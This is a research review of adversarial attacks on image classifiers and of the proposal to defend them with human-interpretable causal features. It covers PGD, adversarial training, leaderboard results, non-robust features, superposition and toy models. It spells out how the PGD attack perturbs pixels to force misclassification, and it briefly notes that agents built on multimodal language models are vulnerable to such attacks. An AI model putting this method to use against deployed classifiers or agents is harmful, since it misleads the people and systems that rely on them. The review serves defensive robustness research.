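# Training classifiers to rely on human-interpretable causal features as a defence against adversarial attacks

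## Adversarial attacks, features and causes

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes in a picture and outputs a label such as "dog" or "stop sign". An attacker can often make it output the wrong label by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call this deliberate change an adversarial attack and the altered picture an adversarial example. One proposed defence is to build classifiers that rely on features a person would use to explain the label and on features that are causally related to the class. Judging this proposal requires some understanding of attacks, the standard defence against them, and what "causal" means.

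### The attack

Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, illustrate the problem with one photograph and VGG-16, a widely used image network trained on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes). They computed three different perturbations, each an array of numbers to add to the pixel values. Each one made the network mislabel the photograph, though a person can hardly tell the altered pictures from the original.

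Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect. A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one per label. From a typical photograph, the nearest border is far away in most random directions but very close in a few, and the attacker looks for one of those few. A simplified example shows why they exist. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. Suppose a classifier's score were a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights of equal size. If the attacker changes every number slightly in the direction that lowers the score, the effects add up to 3,072 times the effect of one change. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about 55 times the effect of one change, 55 being roughly the square root of 3,072.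 For small enough changes to an image, a weighted sum also closely approximates the change in a deep network's score, with weights given by the network's gradient at that image.

The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much an attacker may change each colour value in an image. Digital images usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but researchers rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so ε appears as a fraction. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker may move each value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the full range, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

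This is a limit in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest change to any one value, so the attacker may alter every value in the image as long as no change exceeds the limit. The ℓ2 norm measures the straight-line length of the perturbation (the square root of the summed squares), and the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes. Results under different norms are not comparable. A common ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, whereas changing every value by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74.

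Write x for the image, y for its correct label, θ for the network's weights and δ for the perturbation. The loss L is the number that training pushes down; it is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem with projected gradient descent (PGD), so called because it descends on the negative of the loss.

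1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Its sign shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Clip. Any value now more than ε from its original goes back to the edge of the budget, and any value outside the range of possible colours goes back into it.
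5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising.

In symbols, with Π for the clipping:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

For the earlier colour value of 120, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, the random start might be 117. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 127 in five steps. The sixth step would give 129, and clipping returns it to 128. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size ε.

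PGD needs the network's gradients, so it is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows the model. It is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks within the perturbation budget. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images, they found peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height. They conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that an isolated higher peak could exist. PGD therefore gives a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do, and this bound can be very loose if a defence makes the gradients misleading.

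### Adversarial training and its present best results

The standard defence puts the attack inside the training procedure. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training, in Mądry and colleagues' formulation, looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

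The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described above, and the outer minimum is training. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels. The attack on the next batch targets the updated weights. If the inner maximum were computed exactly and the resulting loss were close to zero on every image, no perturbation within the budget could succeed on those images. No one has come close to this on photographs. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and they found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify unaltered images.

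Adversarial training also needs more computation. With ten PGD steps per batch, each update takes roughly eleven times as many passes through the network as in ordinary training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) identifies this extra computation as the obstacle to scaling the method up, and notes that record results on CIFAR-10 had come to depend on 50 million additional training images.

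RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks the results of this effort. It lists each model's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under attack. The attack is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, or a stronger attack if somebody has found one. For ImageNet, the table below draws on the model list that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish with the *RobustBench* software. Both sets of figures are as of spring 2026.

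| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training (ResNet-50) | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best entry (Swin-L) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Any rival defence tested with the same budget and norm should be compared with these numbers. The best CIFAR-10 entry used 300 million synthetic images in training. A competitor scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, higher than the leader, but a further attack reduced its score to 73.10%. The table may also lag behind the research. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at this budget, none newer than 2024.

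The clean accuracies in the table understate how much accuracy adversarial training loses, because the best robust models are large and the ordinary models listed beside them are not. On ImageNet, the robust model even has the higher clean accuracy. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinarily trained one of the same or a closely related architecture and found an average loss in clean accuracy of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ten most robust ImageNet models are 13 points behind the best ordinary classifiers of any architecture.

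A further limitation, more relevant to what follows, is that adversarial training protects against perturbations within a budget, and that budget is only a stand-in for the changes that make no difference to a person. Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models on images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinarily trained model classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly, although adversarial training did help on average across many kinds of corruption. People have no great trouble with either fog or an 8/255 perturbation, so these networks have not learned to use quite the same features as people.

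Large vision-language models, which take in images and text together and train on far more data, also appear to be vulnerable to adversarial attacks, though the evidence is thin. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, cites an analysis of agents built on multimodal language models. The analysis found systematic weaknesses under adversarial perturbation, both in how the agents matched words to parts of an image and in how they used tools. This evidence is second-hand and concerns agents, and it does not show how often an attack within 8/255 succeeds against the newest models. PGD still applies in principle, because the image passes through a network whose gradients can be computed by anybody who holds the weights.

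### How a photograph comes about

To call a feature causal is to make a claim about what produces what, and the usual way to state such claims exactly is a structural causal model. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, define it as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with one equation per variable:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(direct causes of Xᵢ, Uᵢ)

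Uᵢ is a random term for everything the diagram leaves out, and the random terms of different variables are independent of each other.

Imagine a collection of photographs of cows and gulls. The animal, what lies behind it and the camera together produce each picture:

image := f(class, background, camera, U)

The place where a picture was taken can make the class and the background correlate even though neither causes the other. Suppose half the pictures come from farms, where 90% of the animals are cows and the ground is always grass, and the other half come from the coast, where 10% are cows and the ground is always sand. Location then influences both the class and the background, and such a common cause is called a confounder. If the farm pictures also come from a different camera, the faint noise of its sensor predicts "cow" as well, and an attacker could plausibly erase or forge that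 noise within a small perturbation budget.

An intervention sets a variable from outside instead of observing it. Among the pictures that show grass, 90% show a cow. Suppose somebody uses an image editor to put grass behind every animal, which is written do(background = grass). The equation for the background no longer applies, the arrow from location to background is gone, and the share of cows among pictures with grass is 50%, the same as in the whole collection. A classifier that had learned "grass means cow" fails on the edited pictures, but one that had learned the animal's shape does not, because the edit does not change how a cow produces a cow-shaped patch in the picture.

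An adversarial perturbation is also an intervention, but on the image. Altering the pixels in a photo of a cow does not change which animal was photographed, so the original label is still correct.

In this example, the class causes the pixels, while the classifier predicts the class from the pixels. Schölkopf and colleagues call such problems anticausal, and they use handwritten digits to show that the causal direction depends on how the data were produced. If a writer receives a list of labels and draws each digit, the label causes the image. If the writer chooses a digit, draws it and notes down the label, her choice causes both. If somebody else labels finished images, the image causes the label. Photographs labelled by human annotators strictly belong to the last case, but the classifier is meant to predict the class of the animal, which existed before the picture. So in most image tasks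 the class produces the pixels, and a so-called "causal feature" is usually an *effect* of the class. For example, hooves appear in a picture because the animal is a cow, but having hooves doesn't make it one.

Schölkopf and colleagues describe weather stations in Austria and Switzerland, where altitude influences temperature. The rule for predicting temperature from altitude should be nearly the same in both countries because it reflects physics, but the rule for predicting altitude from temperature may differ because it also depends on how many stations each country has at each height. Predicting a class from an image is like predicting altitude from temperature, since both infer a cause from its effect. Even if the way cows produce pictures stays fixed, the best guess from a blurry picture changes with how common cows are. A feature caused by the class can also be easy to forge. An animal's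 class determines whether it has hooves, but an attacker can still alter the hooves in a picture by editing the pixels afterwards.

### Three uses of "causal feature"

The phrase has at least three meanings in research papers, and a claim that is true under one can be false under another.

The term "causal feature" can mean a hidden factor that determines the label. For example, when someone writes a digit, their choice of digit determines both the drawing and the recorded label, but the choice itself is not in the data. A method that uses this meaning has to infer the factor from the image, and a person may not be able to name what it infers.

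"Causal feature" can mean a stable effect of the class, such as hooves or the outline of a digit. Such a feature stays associated with the class when backgrounds, cameras and collection methods change. This meaning is the closest to the reasons people give for a label, and the natural one to assume when an author does not specify.

"Causal feature" can also mean an internal unit of the network whose removal changes the output. The intervention here is on the model rather than the world. A unit that responds to grass is a causal feature in this sense if switching it off changes the output from "cow" to "gull", even though the classifier should ignore grass.

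The proposed defence is to make a classifier's output depend only on features that a person can name and recognise and that the class itself produces by a stable mechanism, even if other features also predict the label. This is meant to stop attackers who can make only small changes to an input, because changing the predicted label would require changing something a person can see.

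## Choosing features: when a cause also resists attack

This defence rests on two premises. The first is that ordinary classifiers fail under attack because they rely on patterns that predict the label but that people do not see, and a small perturbation can reverse those patterns. The second is that causal features have a stable link to the class, so a classifier built on them should be harder to fool. Together, the premises suggest keeping the causal features and discarding the rest. Experiments support the first premise fairly well, though researchers disagree about what the patterns are. The second premise is too weak to justify selecting features this way, because a feature with a stable link to the class can still be easy to change within the attacker's perturbation budget. A feature can also be hard to change without having a stable link.

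### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the claim about unseen patterns an exact form. For them a feature is any function f that takes an image and returns a number, so "how furry is this picture?" is a feature, and so is an arbitrary weighted sum of pixel values. They rescale every feature to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature useful if it correlates with the label:

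average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

They call it robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation the attacker can apply to each image:

average of [ the minimum of y · f(x + δ) over the allowed δ ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets only the first condition. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can alter it to indicate the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favour ears or a tail over an equally predictive pattern that no person would notice.

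To find out whether non-robust features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove them from the CIFAR-10 training images. Nobody can list these features, so they used an adversarially trained network to determine what to keep. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and changed its pixels until it produced activations similar to x's in the network's last layer before the output. They added the resulting image to a new training set with x's label. This image shares with x the features that the robust network uses, while its other features come from an unrelated image and should have no systematic link to the label. They then trained a new network on these images without adversarial training and tested it on the original test images with ℓ2 perturbations.

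| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images filtered through a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images filtered through an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Filtering through an ordinary network gave almost no robustness, so the gain does not come from the filtering procedure itself. Changing the data alone produced substantial robustness, but adversarial training produced far more. Part of this gap comes from the difference between filtered and real pictures. At ε = 0.25, the same kind of network kept 62.49% accuracy on unseen filtered pictures and 48.27% on real ones.

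The better-known experiment uses labels that look wrong. Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 image, chose a different target class, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network output the target, and relabelled the image with that class. In one version the target was always the next class on the list, so a person looking through the training set would see dogs labelled as frogs and frogs labelled as horses. A new network trained on this set still gave the true label for 43.7% of the unaltered test images, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

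The visible content is unlikely to explain this result, because under the fixed rule a network that learned from it would have learned to call dogs frogs and scored close to zero. When Ilyas and colleagues built the same dataset with a robust network, whose output small perturbations rarely change, the network trained on it scored 5.8% by the true labels and 65.5% by the shifted ones. With a standard network and targets chosen at random, accuracy on the true labels was 63.3%, though a little visible information may have leaked into the new labels. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% for random targets and 64.4% for the fixed rule. So the perturbations contain patterns that predict the class of ordinary images, and ordinary training picks up these patterns even when the visible content points to a different class.

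This could also explain why an attack computed for one network often works on another, since both would have learned similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule dataset, and those that learned more from it were also fooled more often by attacks on the original network. They don't claim that non-robust features are the only source of adversarial examples. They note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool a network but from which a new network cannot learn anything useful.

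These experiments don't test whether features are causal. A non-robust feature need not be spurious. It could be the fine texture of fur, which is clearly an effect of the class. The classifiers trained on "wrong" labels even did reasonably well on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, with 55% accuracy for random targets and 44% for the fixed rule. The unseen patterns still predicted the class on this new test set, though it is only a mild change of conditions.

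### What the patterns might be

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for features of this kind in the simplest possible place, among weighted sums of pixel values. If a is the list of weights and s is the scaling that brings the variance to one, the definition of robust usefulness splits into two terms:

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε · ‖a‖* / s

For an ℓ∞ budget, ‖a‖* is the sum of the absolute weights, because the attacker can push every pixel by ε in the harmful direction. For an ℓ2 budget, it is the ℓ2 norm of the weights. The term after the minus sign compares how far an attacker can move the feature with how much the feature varies among ordinary images.

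Goh computed how useful and how robust the main patterns of variation in CIFAR-10's trucks and frogs were. The fine-grained patterns were fragile and not very useful, and no pattern he plotted was both useful and fragile. He could construct such features in two ways. The first is to add up many weak, fragile patterns, each with the sign that matches the label, which gives a sum that is useful but still fragile. The second is to blend a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The blend meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although all of its usefulness comes from the robust part. Goh regards this contamination as a flaw in the definition. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their framework allows it, but replied that contamination can't explain the fixed-rule result. If the features were only blends, the perturbation would flip just the useless part, the new network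 would tie the useful part to the wrong label, and it would fail on the test images.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that the patterns deserve to be called features. A meaningless mark becomes useful for classification if somebody plants it in every training image of one class, so usefulness under one kind of training does little to show that a pattern is a real feature. Li and colleagues rebuilt the filtered datasets and trained networks on them in four ways. Besides ordinary training with labels, they used three methods without labels. Contrastive learning trains the network to give two altered copies of a picture similar descriptions, masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion modelling trains it to remove noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a simple linear classifier to the network's internal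 description of the images. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches on the original images, and took the lowest of the four ratios.

On CIFAR-10, the worst ratio was 0.791 for images filtered through a robust network and 0.307 for images filtered through an ordinary one. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figures were 0.672 and 0.134. The gap was much smaller when networks were trained with labels, at 0.880 against 0.645 on Tiny-ImageNet. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that one way of training happens to exploit. Consistent with this, attacks transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between models trained in different ways, even when they had the same architecture.

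This weakens the premise less than the paper's title suggests. To fool a classifier trained with labels, an attacker needs only the patterns that such classifiers use, whether or not those patterns are "real". A pattern that is useful in only one kind of training is also a good candidate for a defender to discard.

Under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, networks trained on the supposedly robust images kept 18.93% accuracy, not far from the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, networks trained with labels kept 12.37% in one set of runs and 3.52% in another, and the worst of the four ways of training kept 0.23%. Some of this drop is due to the larger attack, since changing every value by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 0.87. But these accuracies are low enough to support Li and colleagues' other conclusion, that cleaning up the data is not enough and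 the model needs treatment too.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers another explanation, which places the cause inside the network. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations. A layer with 512 units has room for only 512 directions at right angles, but it can fit in many more if the directions overlap slightly and few features are active in any one picture. Because of the overlap, an active feature makes every feature it overlaps with look slightly active too. The network can suppress these false signals with a threshold as long as they stay small, but an attacker can make them add up. If fifty features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.1, the target rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, even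 if all fifty are unrelated to it in meaning. The error then passes to the next layer, where the attacker can add to it in the same way.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. When they made each feature rarer in the data, the networks packed in more features, and vulnerability rose with the packing, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the packing, and features overlapped about twice as much on average in an ordinary network as in a robust one. For ResNet18, a real image network, they could test only how robustness affects superposition, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real network directly. As a proxy for superposition, they measured how well sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations down into many rarely active features,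 could reconstruct those activations. The reconstructions were better for more robust networks.

The toy results are convincing for toy networks, but for real ones they only make superposition a plausible contributor to adversarial vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis claim slightly more, that it is at least one cause and possibly the main one. They also suggest that the "wrong label" results occur because the perturbations activate overlapping combinations of useful features, but none of their experiments tests this explanation.

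If Ilyas and colleagues are right about the main source of adversarial vulnerability, choosing better features removes much of it. If superposition is a large part of the problem, a classifier that relies only on hooves could still fail, because an attacker can change the network's internal signal for "hooves" through fifty unrelated features. Both explanations could easily be true at once.

### What stability promises

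The stability argument comes from Schölkopf and colleagues, who base it on what they call the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, the process that generates the data consists of separate modules, and changing one leaves the others as they were. A small change in circumstances should therefore usually alter only one or a few modules. This is why, in the earlier example, the classifier that had learned the cow's shape still worked when the background changed.

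So far this concerns changes that happen in the world. Schölkopf and colleagues cautiously extend it to attacks, writing that if a predictor approximates a causal mechanism, one may expect adversarial examples to be "harder to find". They attach conditions to this expectation, each of which can fail.

They assume that the input causes the label, so that one of the modules is more or less the classification function. Most image tasks are anticausal and don't meet this condition. The modeller must also specify which interventions are allowed. A structural equation is by definition valid under all of those interventions, but not necessarily under others. If arbitrary pixel changes are not among them, we can't infer stability under pixel changes from stability under changes of scenery. Finally, the predictor only approximates the mechanism, and an attacker can exploit errors in the approximation,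 as acknowledged in a footnote. A predictor with millions of weights fitted to finite data will have some of these errors.

Their example of a lender shows where the argument does work. Suppose a bank predicts repayment from an applicant's debts and address. Applicants who want a better score can pay off debts, which probably makes them likelier to repay, or move to a richer neighbourhood, which probably doesn't. If the bank scores only debts, the causal feature, applicants can't raise their scores by moving, and those who pay off debts deserve their higher scores. But this protection depends on applicants having to change their actual circumstances. An applicant who falsifies the debt figure on the form defeats the causal score as easily as any other, and an attacker who edits pixels is in the same position.

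Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues (2024) do not address this difference in *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning*. They survey methods that pick causal features out of data and present robustness to attack as one of four benefits. In their hiring example, a causal method would look at a candidate's skills and ignore the prestige of the university, and the attacker is a candidate who overstates qualifications. But such a candidate would overstate skills, which are the feature the causal method relies on.

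Their definition of "causal feature" is also broader than a stable effect of the class. It covers the label's Markov blanket, which consists of the label's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once these are known, no other variable adds information about the label. In the cow-and-gull diagram, the blanket includes the background and the camera because they also cause the picture. Including the background makes some sense, since knowing that the ground is green helps one make out the animal. But a blanket-finding method may therefore keep the backgrounds that someone is using it to remove. The definition also doesn't include the size of a perturbation.

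### A model in which the causal features are the fragile ones

How much the size matters is easy to see in a model from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, equally common. Each input has one strong feature and many weak ones:

x₁ = y with probability 0.95, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x₁₀₁ are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0.2y and variance 1

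The mean of 0.2 and the count of 100 weak features are round figures chosen here for simplicity. Tsipras and colleagues do not fix either value.

The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 58% of the time. The average of all hundred has the same mean, 0.2y, but its standard deviation is only 0.1, so its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction. The average is therefore right 97.7% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature. The best possible classifier uses the strong and weak features together and reaches about 99.2%.

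An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 can shift every weak feature by 0.4 against the label, which turns its mean from 0.2y into −0.2y. The average of the weak features then looks like an average from the other class and is right 2.3% of the time. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.6 at worst, which is still positive, so a classifier that uses only its sign keeps its 95% accuracy. The weighted sum that was best on clean data falls to about 6% accuracy.

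Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid this trade-off. If the strong feature is right 95% of the time, any classifier with a clean error of at most δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ against this attacker. A clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. The theorem depends on the only robust feature being imperfect. Ilyas and colleagues describe similar data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training fails to find it. So the theorem doesn't prove that robustness always requires giving up accuracy.

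Tsipras and colleagues also tested this lesson on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. An ordinarily trained linear classifier gave weight even to pixels that correlated weakly with the label. When they trained one on only the better-correlated pixels, it was robust without adversarial training. As they added more pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. Feature selection therefore worked as a defence, at least for a linear classifier on simple images, but they selected pixels by strength of correlation, without considering causation.

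The model doesn't specify which of its features are causal, so we can choose. Suppose the classes are cows and gulls, and the strong feature is the background, which matches the animal 95% of the time because of where the photographer went. The hundred weak features are faint traces of hair or feathers, each at a different place in the picture, and all are true effects of the class. Using only the causal features then means discarding the background and keeping the traces, which raises clean accuracy from 95% to 97.7% but lowers robust accuracy from 95% to 2.3%.

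The background predicts nothing once its link with the class breaks, so it is not the better choice. Adding two more cases to the model gives all four combinations of feature strength and dependence on the class. The traces of the camera's sensor noise are a hundred weak features, like the hair, but they depend on the camera. The animal's outline is as strong a feature as the background, but it depends on the class.

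| Feature used | Original collection | Background and camera assigned at random | Attack with ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background (strong, not causal) | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Sensor noise (weak, not causal) | 97.7% | 50% | 2.3% |
| Hair and feathers (weak, causal) | 97.7% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Outline (strong, causal) | 95% | 95% | 95% |

A feature's accuracy after a change of scenery depends on whether it is causal, and its accuracy under attack depends on its strength. Only the outline stays accurate in both cases, although it is not the most accurate feature on the original collection. Training for clean accuracy alone would use the outline but would also give a lot of weight to the fragile features.

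### Adversarial training and the background

Adversarial training selects only for robustness, so it might push a network towards spurious features if those features are robust. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows that it does, both in theory and in real networks.

In their theoretical model, a quantity depends on some "core" features, while other "spurious" features correlate with the core ones but add nothing beyond them. The model predicts the quantity with a weighted sum of all the features. An attacker with budget ε can move the prediction by up to ε times a certain norm of the weights, so adversarial training favours weights with a small norm. For an ℓ2 attack, this norm is the ℓ2 length. Splitting a weight of 1 on a core feature into 0.5 on that feature and 0.5 on a spurious one reduces the length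 from 1 to about 0.71. The attacker then does less damage because, in effect, the budget has to be spread over more features. Spurious features are therefore worth using even if they make the prediction slightly worse.

Against an ℓ∞ attack, the relevant norm is the sum of the absolute weights. Splitting the weight between the core and spurious features doesn't reduce this sum, since 0.5 + 0.5 is still 1, unless the spurious feature has a larger scale. If it varies three times as much as the core feature, it needs only a third of the weight, so the sum falls to about 0.67 and the model comes to rely on the spurious feature. A background is a good example because it fills most of the picture and usually differs a lot between classes.

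To test this in real networks, Moayeri and colleagues compared ordinary ResNets with twenty adversarially trained ones, ten trained against ℓ2 attacks and ten against ℓ∞ attacks. One benchmark, ImageNet-9, keeps the animal or object the same and takes the background either from another picture of the same class or from a random class. When the background changed from matching to random, accuracy fell by 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet50 and by 18.9% for one trained against strong ℓ2 attacks. The absolute drop was larger than for the ordinary networks in nine of the ten ℓ2 models, but only in five of the ten ℓ∞ models. On Waterbirds, where land birds and water birds appear on land or water, it was larger in all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ℓ∞ models.

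Two further tests help to identify the reason. Robust networks lost about the same share of their accuracy as standard networks on corruptions such as blur and noise, which affect the object and its surroundings alike. They lost a larger share than standard networks on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that people took of household objects at home, against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles. The larger loss occurred where a spurious link had broken, and the robust networks' lower overall accuracy doesn't explain it.

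Moayeri and colleagues also added a spurious cue to CIFAR-10. They tinted images slightly red for five of the classes and slightly green for the others, and varied how reliably the tint matched the class. The networks did better under attack when the tint was more reliable, as long as the test images had it too. The benefit was up to four times as large as on clean images. The tint is contrived, but it plays the same role in a real network as the background cue does in the toy model.

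The evidence is strong for ℓ2 training and mixed for ℓ∞ training, which is the kind used for the standard leaderboard figures. All twenty networks are small by current standards. Despite these limits, the evidence shows that a network with high robust accuracy doesn't necessarily rely on the class's own features, and some of that accuracy may come from the image background.

### Four tests for a candidate feature

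A feature used in this defence must be stable, nameable, large relative to the attacker's perturbation budget, and readable by a detector that itself resists attack. These requirements are independent enough that each needs its own check.

Stability is the only one of the four that is about causes, and data from a single collection can't establish it. In the toy model, the outline and the background look identical until someone breaks the link between the background and the class. Swapping the backgrounds, as ImageNet-9 does, breaks it directly. Comparing collections from different places and cameras is a weaker substitute, because they may all share the same confounder. Either way, a claim that a feature is stable is incomplete unless it lists the changes under which the feature has to hold.

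A feature also needs a name that people can apply to a picture. Nobody can remove grass from a picture, or mark it as irrelevant, without knowing that it is grass. A name also matters because the defence is meant to force attackers into changes a person would notice, though experiments must check that those changes don't sway the person too. Ilyas and colleagues similarly argue that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of its output can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network, so they think that robust, interpretable models will need "human priors" built into the training. A good name doesn't make a feature large, though, since "hairy" is a good name for the hundred faint traces that failed.

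Goh's formula measures size, at least for features that are weighted sums. In the toy model, the outline and the average of the hundred hair-and-feather traces are almost equally useful before any attack, at 0.90 and 0.89. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 takes 0.4 off the outline and 1.79 off the average, which leaves a robust usefulness of 0.50 for the outline and −0.89 for the average. The average fails at a budget of 0.2, while the outline fails when the budget reaches 1, half the distance between its two values.

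In images, a feature's size means its contrast and how it spreads over the pixels. An attacker who may change each pixel value by up to 8 can't erase a black pen stroke on white paper, because the stroke differs from the paper by up to 255 steps. The same attacker can erase a texture whose light and dark parts differ by ten steps, by moving the light parts down five and the dark parts up five. Whether a feature passes therefore depends on the norm and the budget, and a feature that passes at 8/255 may fail at 32/255. Large features, such as the background, can also be spurious, so a feature that passes this test still needs to be tested for stability.

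The toy model omits the last difficulty because it gives the classifier the value of the outline directly. A real classifier has to compute the outline from thousands of pixel values, usually with a neural network. An attacker only needs to change the feature detector's output, and can do so without changing the cow's actual outline or even the outline a person would trace in the picture.

Goh's blended features show how a small flaw in a detector can make a good feature easy to attack. Suppose a detector reads an outline, +1 or −1, but training also leaves it with a weight of 0.05 on each of a hundred inputs that contain only noise of variance 1. On unaltered images, the noise typically adds an error of 0.5, and the detector gets the outline right 97.7% of the time. If the outline is +1, an attacker who can change each input by up to 0.4 can lower the reading by 0.4 through the outline and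 by 100 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 2 through the noise inputs. The reading falls from 1 to −1.4 on average, and the detector is now right 0.3% of the time. The classifier fails because its detector does, even though the outline is still a stable, nameable and large feature.

This quantifies the point Schölkopf and colleagues make in a footnote, and superposition is one way such stray weights could arise in a deep network. It also exposes a circularity in the defence. A detector for wheels is itself an image classifier, with the labels "wheel" and "no wheel", and if it is trained in the ordinary way, there is no reason to expect it to be less fragile than a classifier for cars. Naming the intermediate step doesn't protect it, and researchers have attacked the detectors in classifiers that decide through named concepts.

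Naming features can divide one hard problem into several that may be easier. A wheel is large and looks much the same on most cars, so it may be possible to train a robust wheel detector even when a robust car classifier isn't feasible. If a classifier requires wheels, windows and headlights together, an attacker has to fool several detectors with a single perturbation. This helps less if the detectors share weaknesses, as they probably do when they share most of their layers. A developer therefore has to attack the detectors directly, one at a time and then jointly, with the norm and budget that the finished classifier is meant to withstand. If the label depends on a single feature, the classifier can't be more reliable under attack than that feature's detector.

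## Training with human marks on images: relevance maps and object parts

After choosing good features, a developer still has to make a network use them. The most direct way is to have people mark the training images, by shading regions or by outlining and naming the parts of each object, and to include the marks in the training loss. Researchers developed most of these methods to stop networks from relying on backgrounds and other spurious cues, and only some of them tested the trained networks against adversarial attacks. Some methods also train on adversarial examples, which gives robustness even without marks, so a fair comparison has to separate the gain due to the marks from the gain due to adversarial training.

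### Penalising sensitivity to irrelevant pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise a network for being sensitive to pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant. They measure sensitivity with the input gradient, the kind that PGD uses, which shows how strongly the network's output responds to each pixel value. For one training image, their loss is:

loss = −log p_y(x) + λ₁ · Σ_d ( A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k(x) )² + λ₂ · Σᵢ θᵢ²

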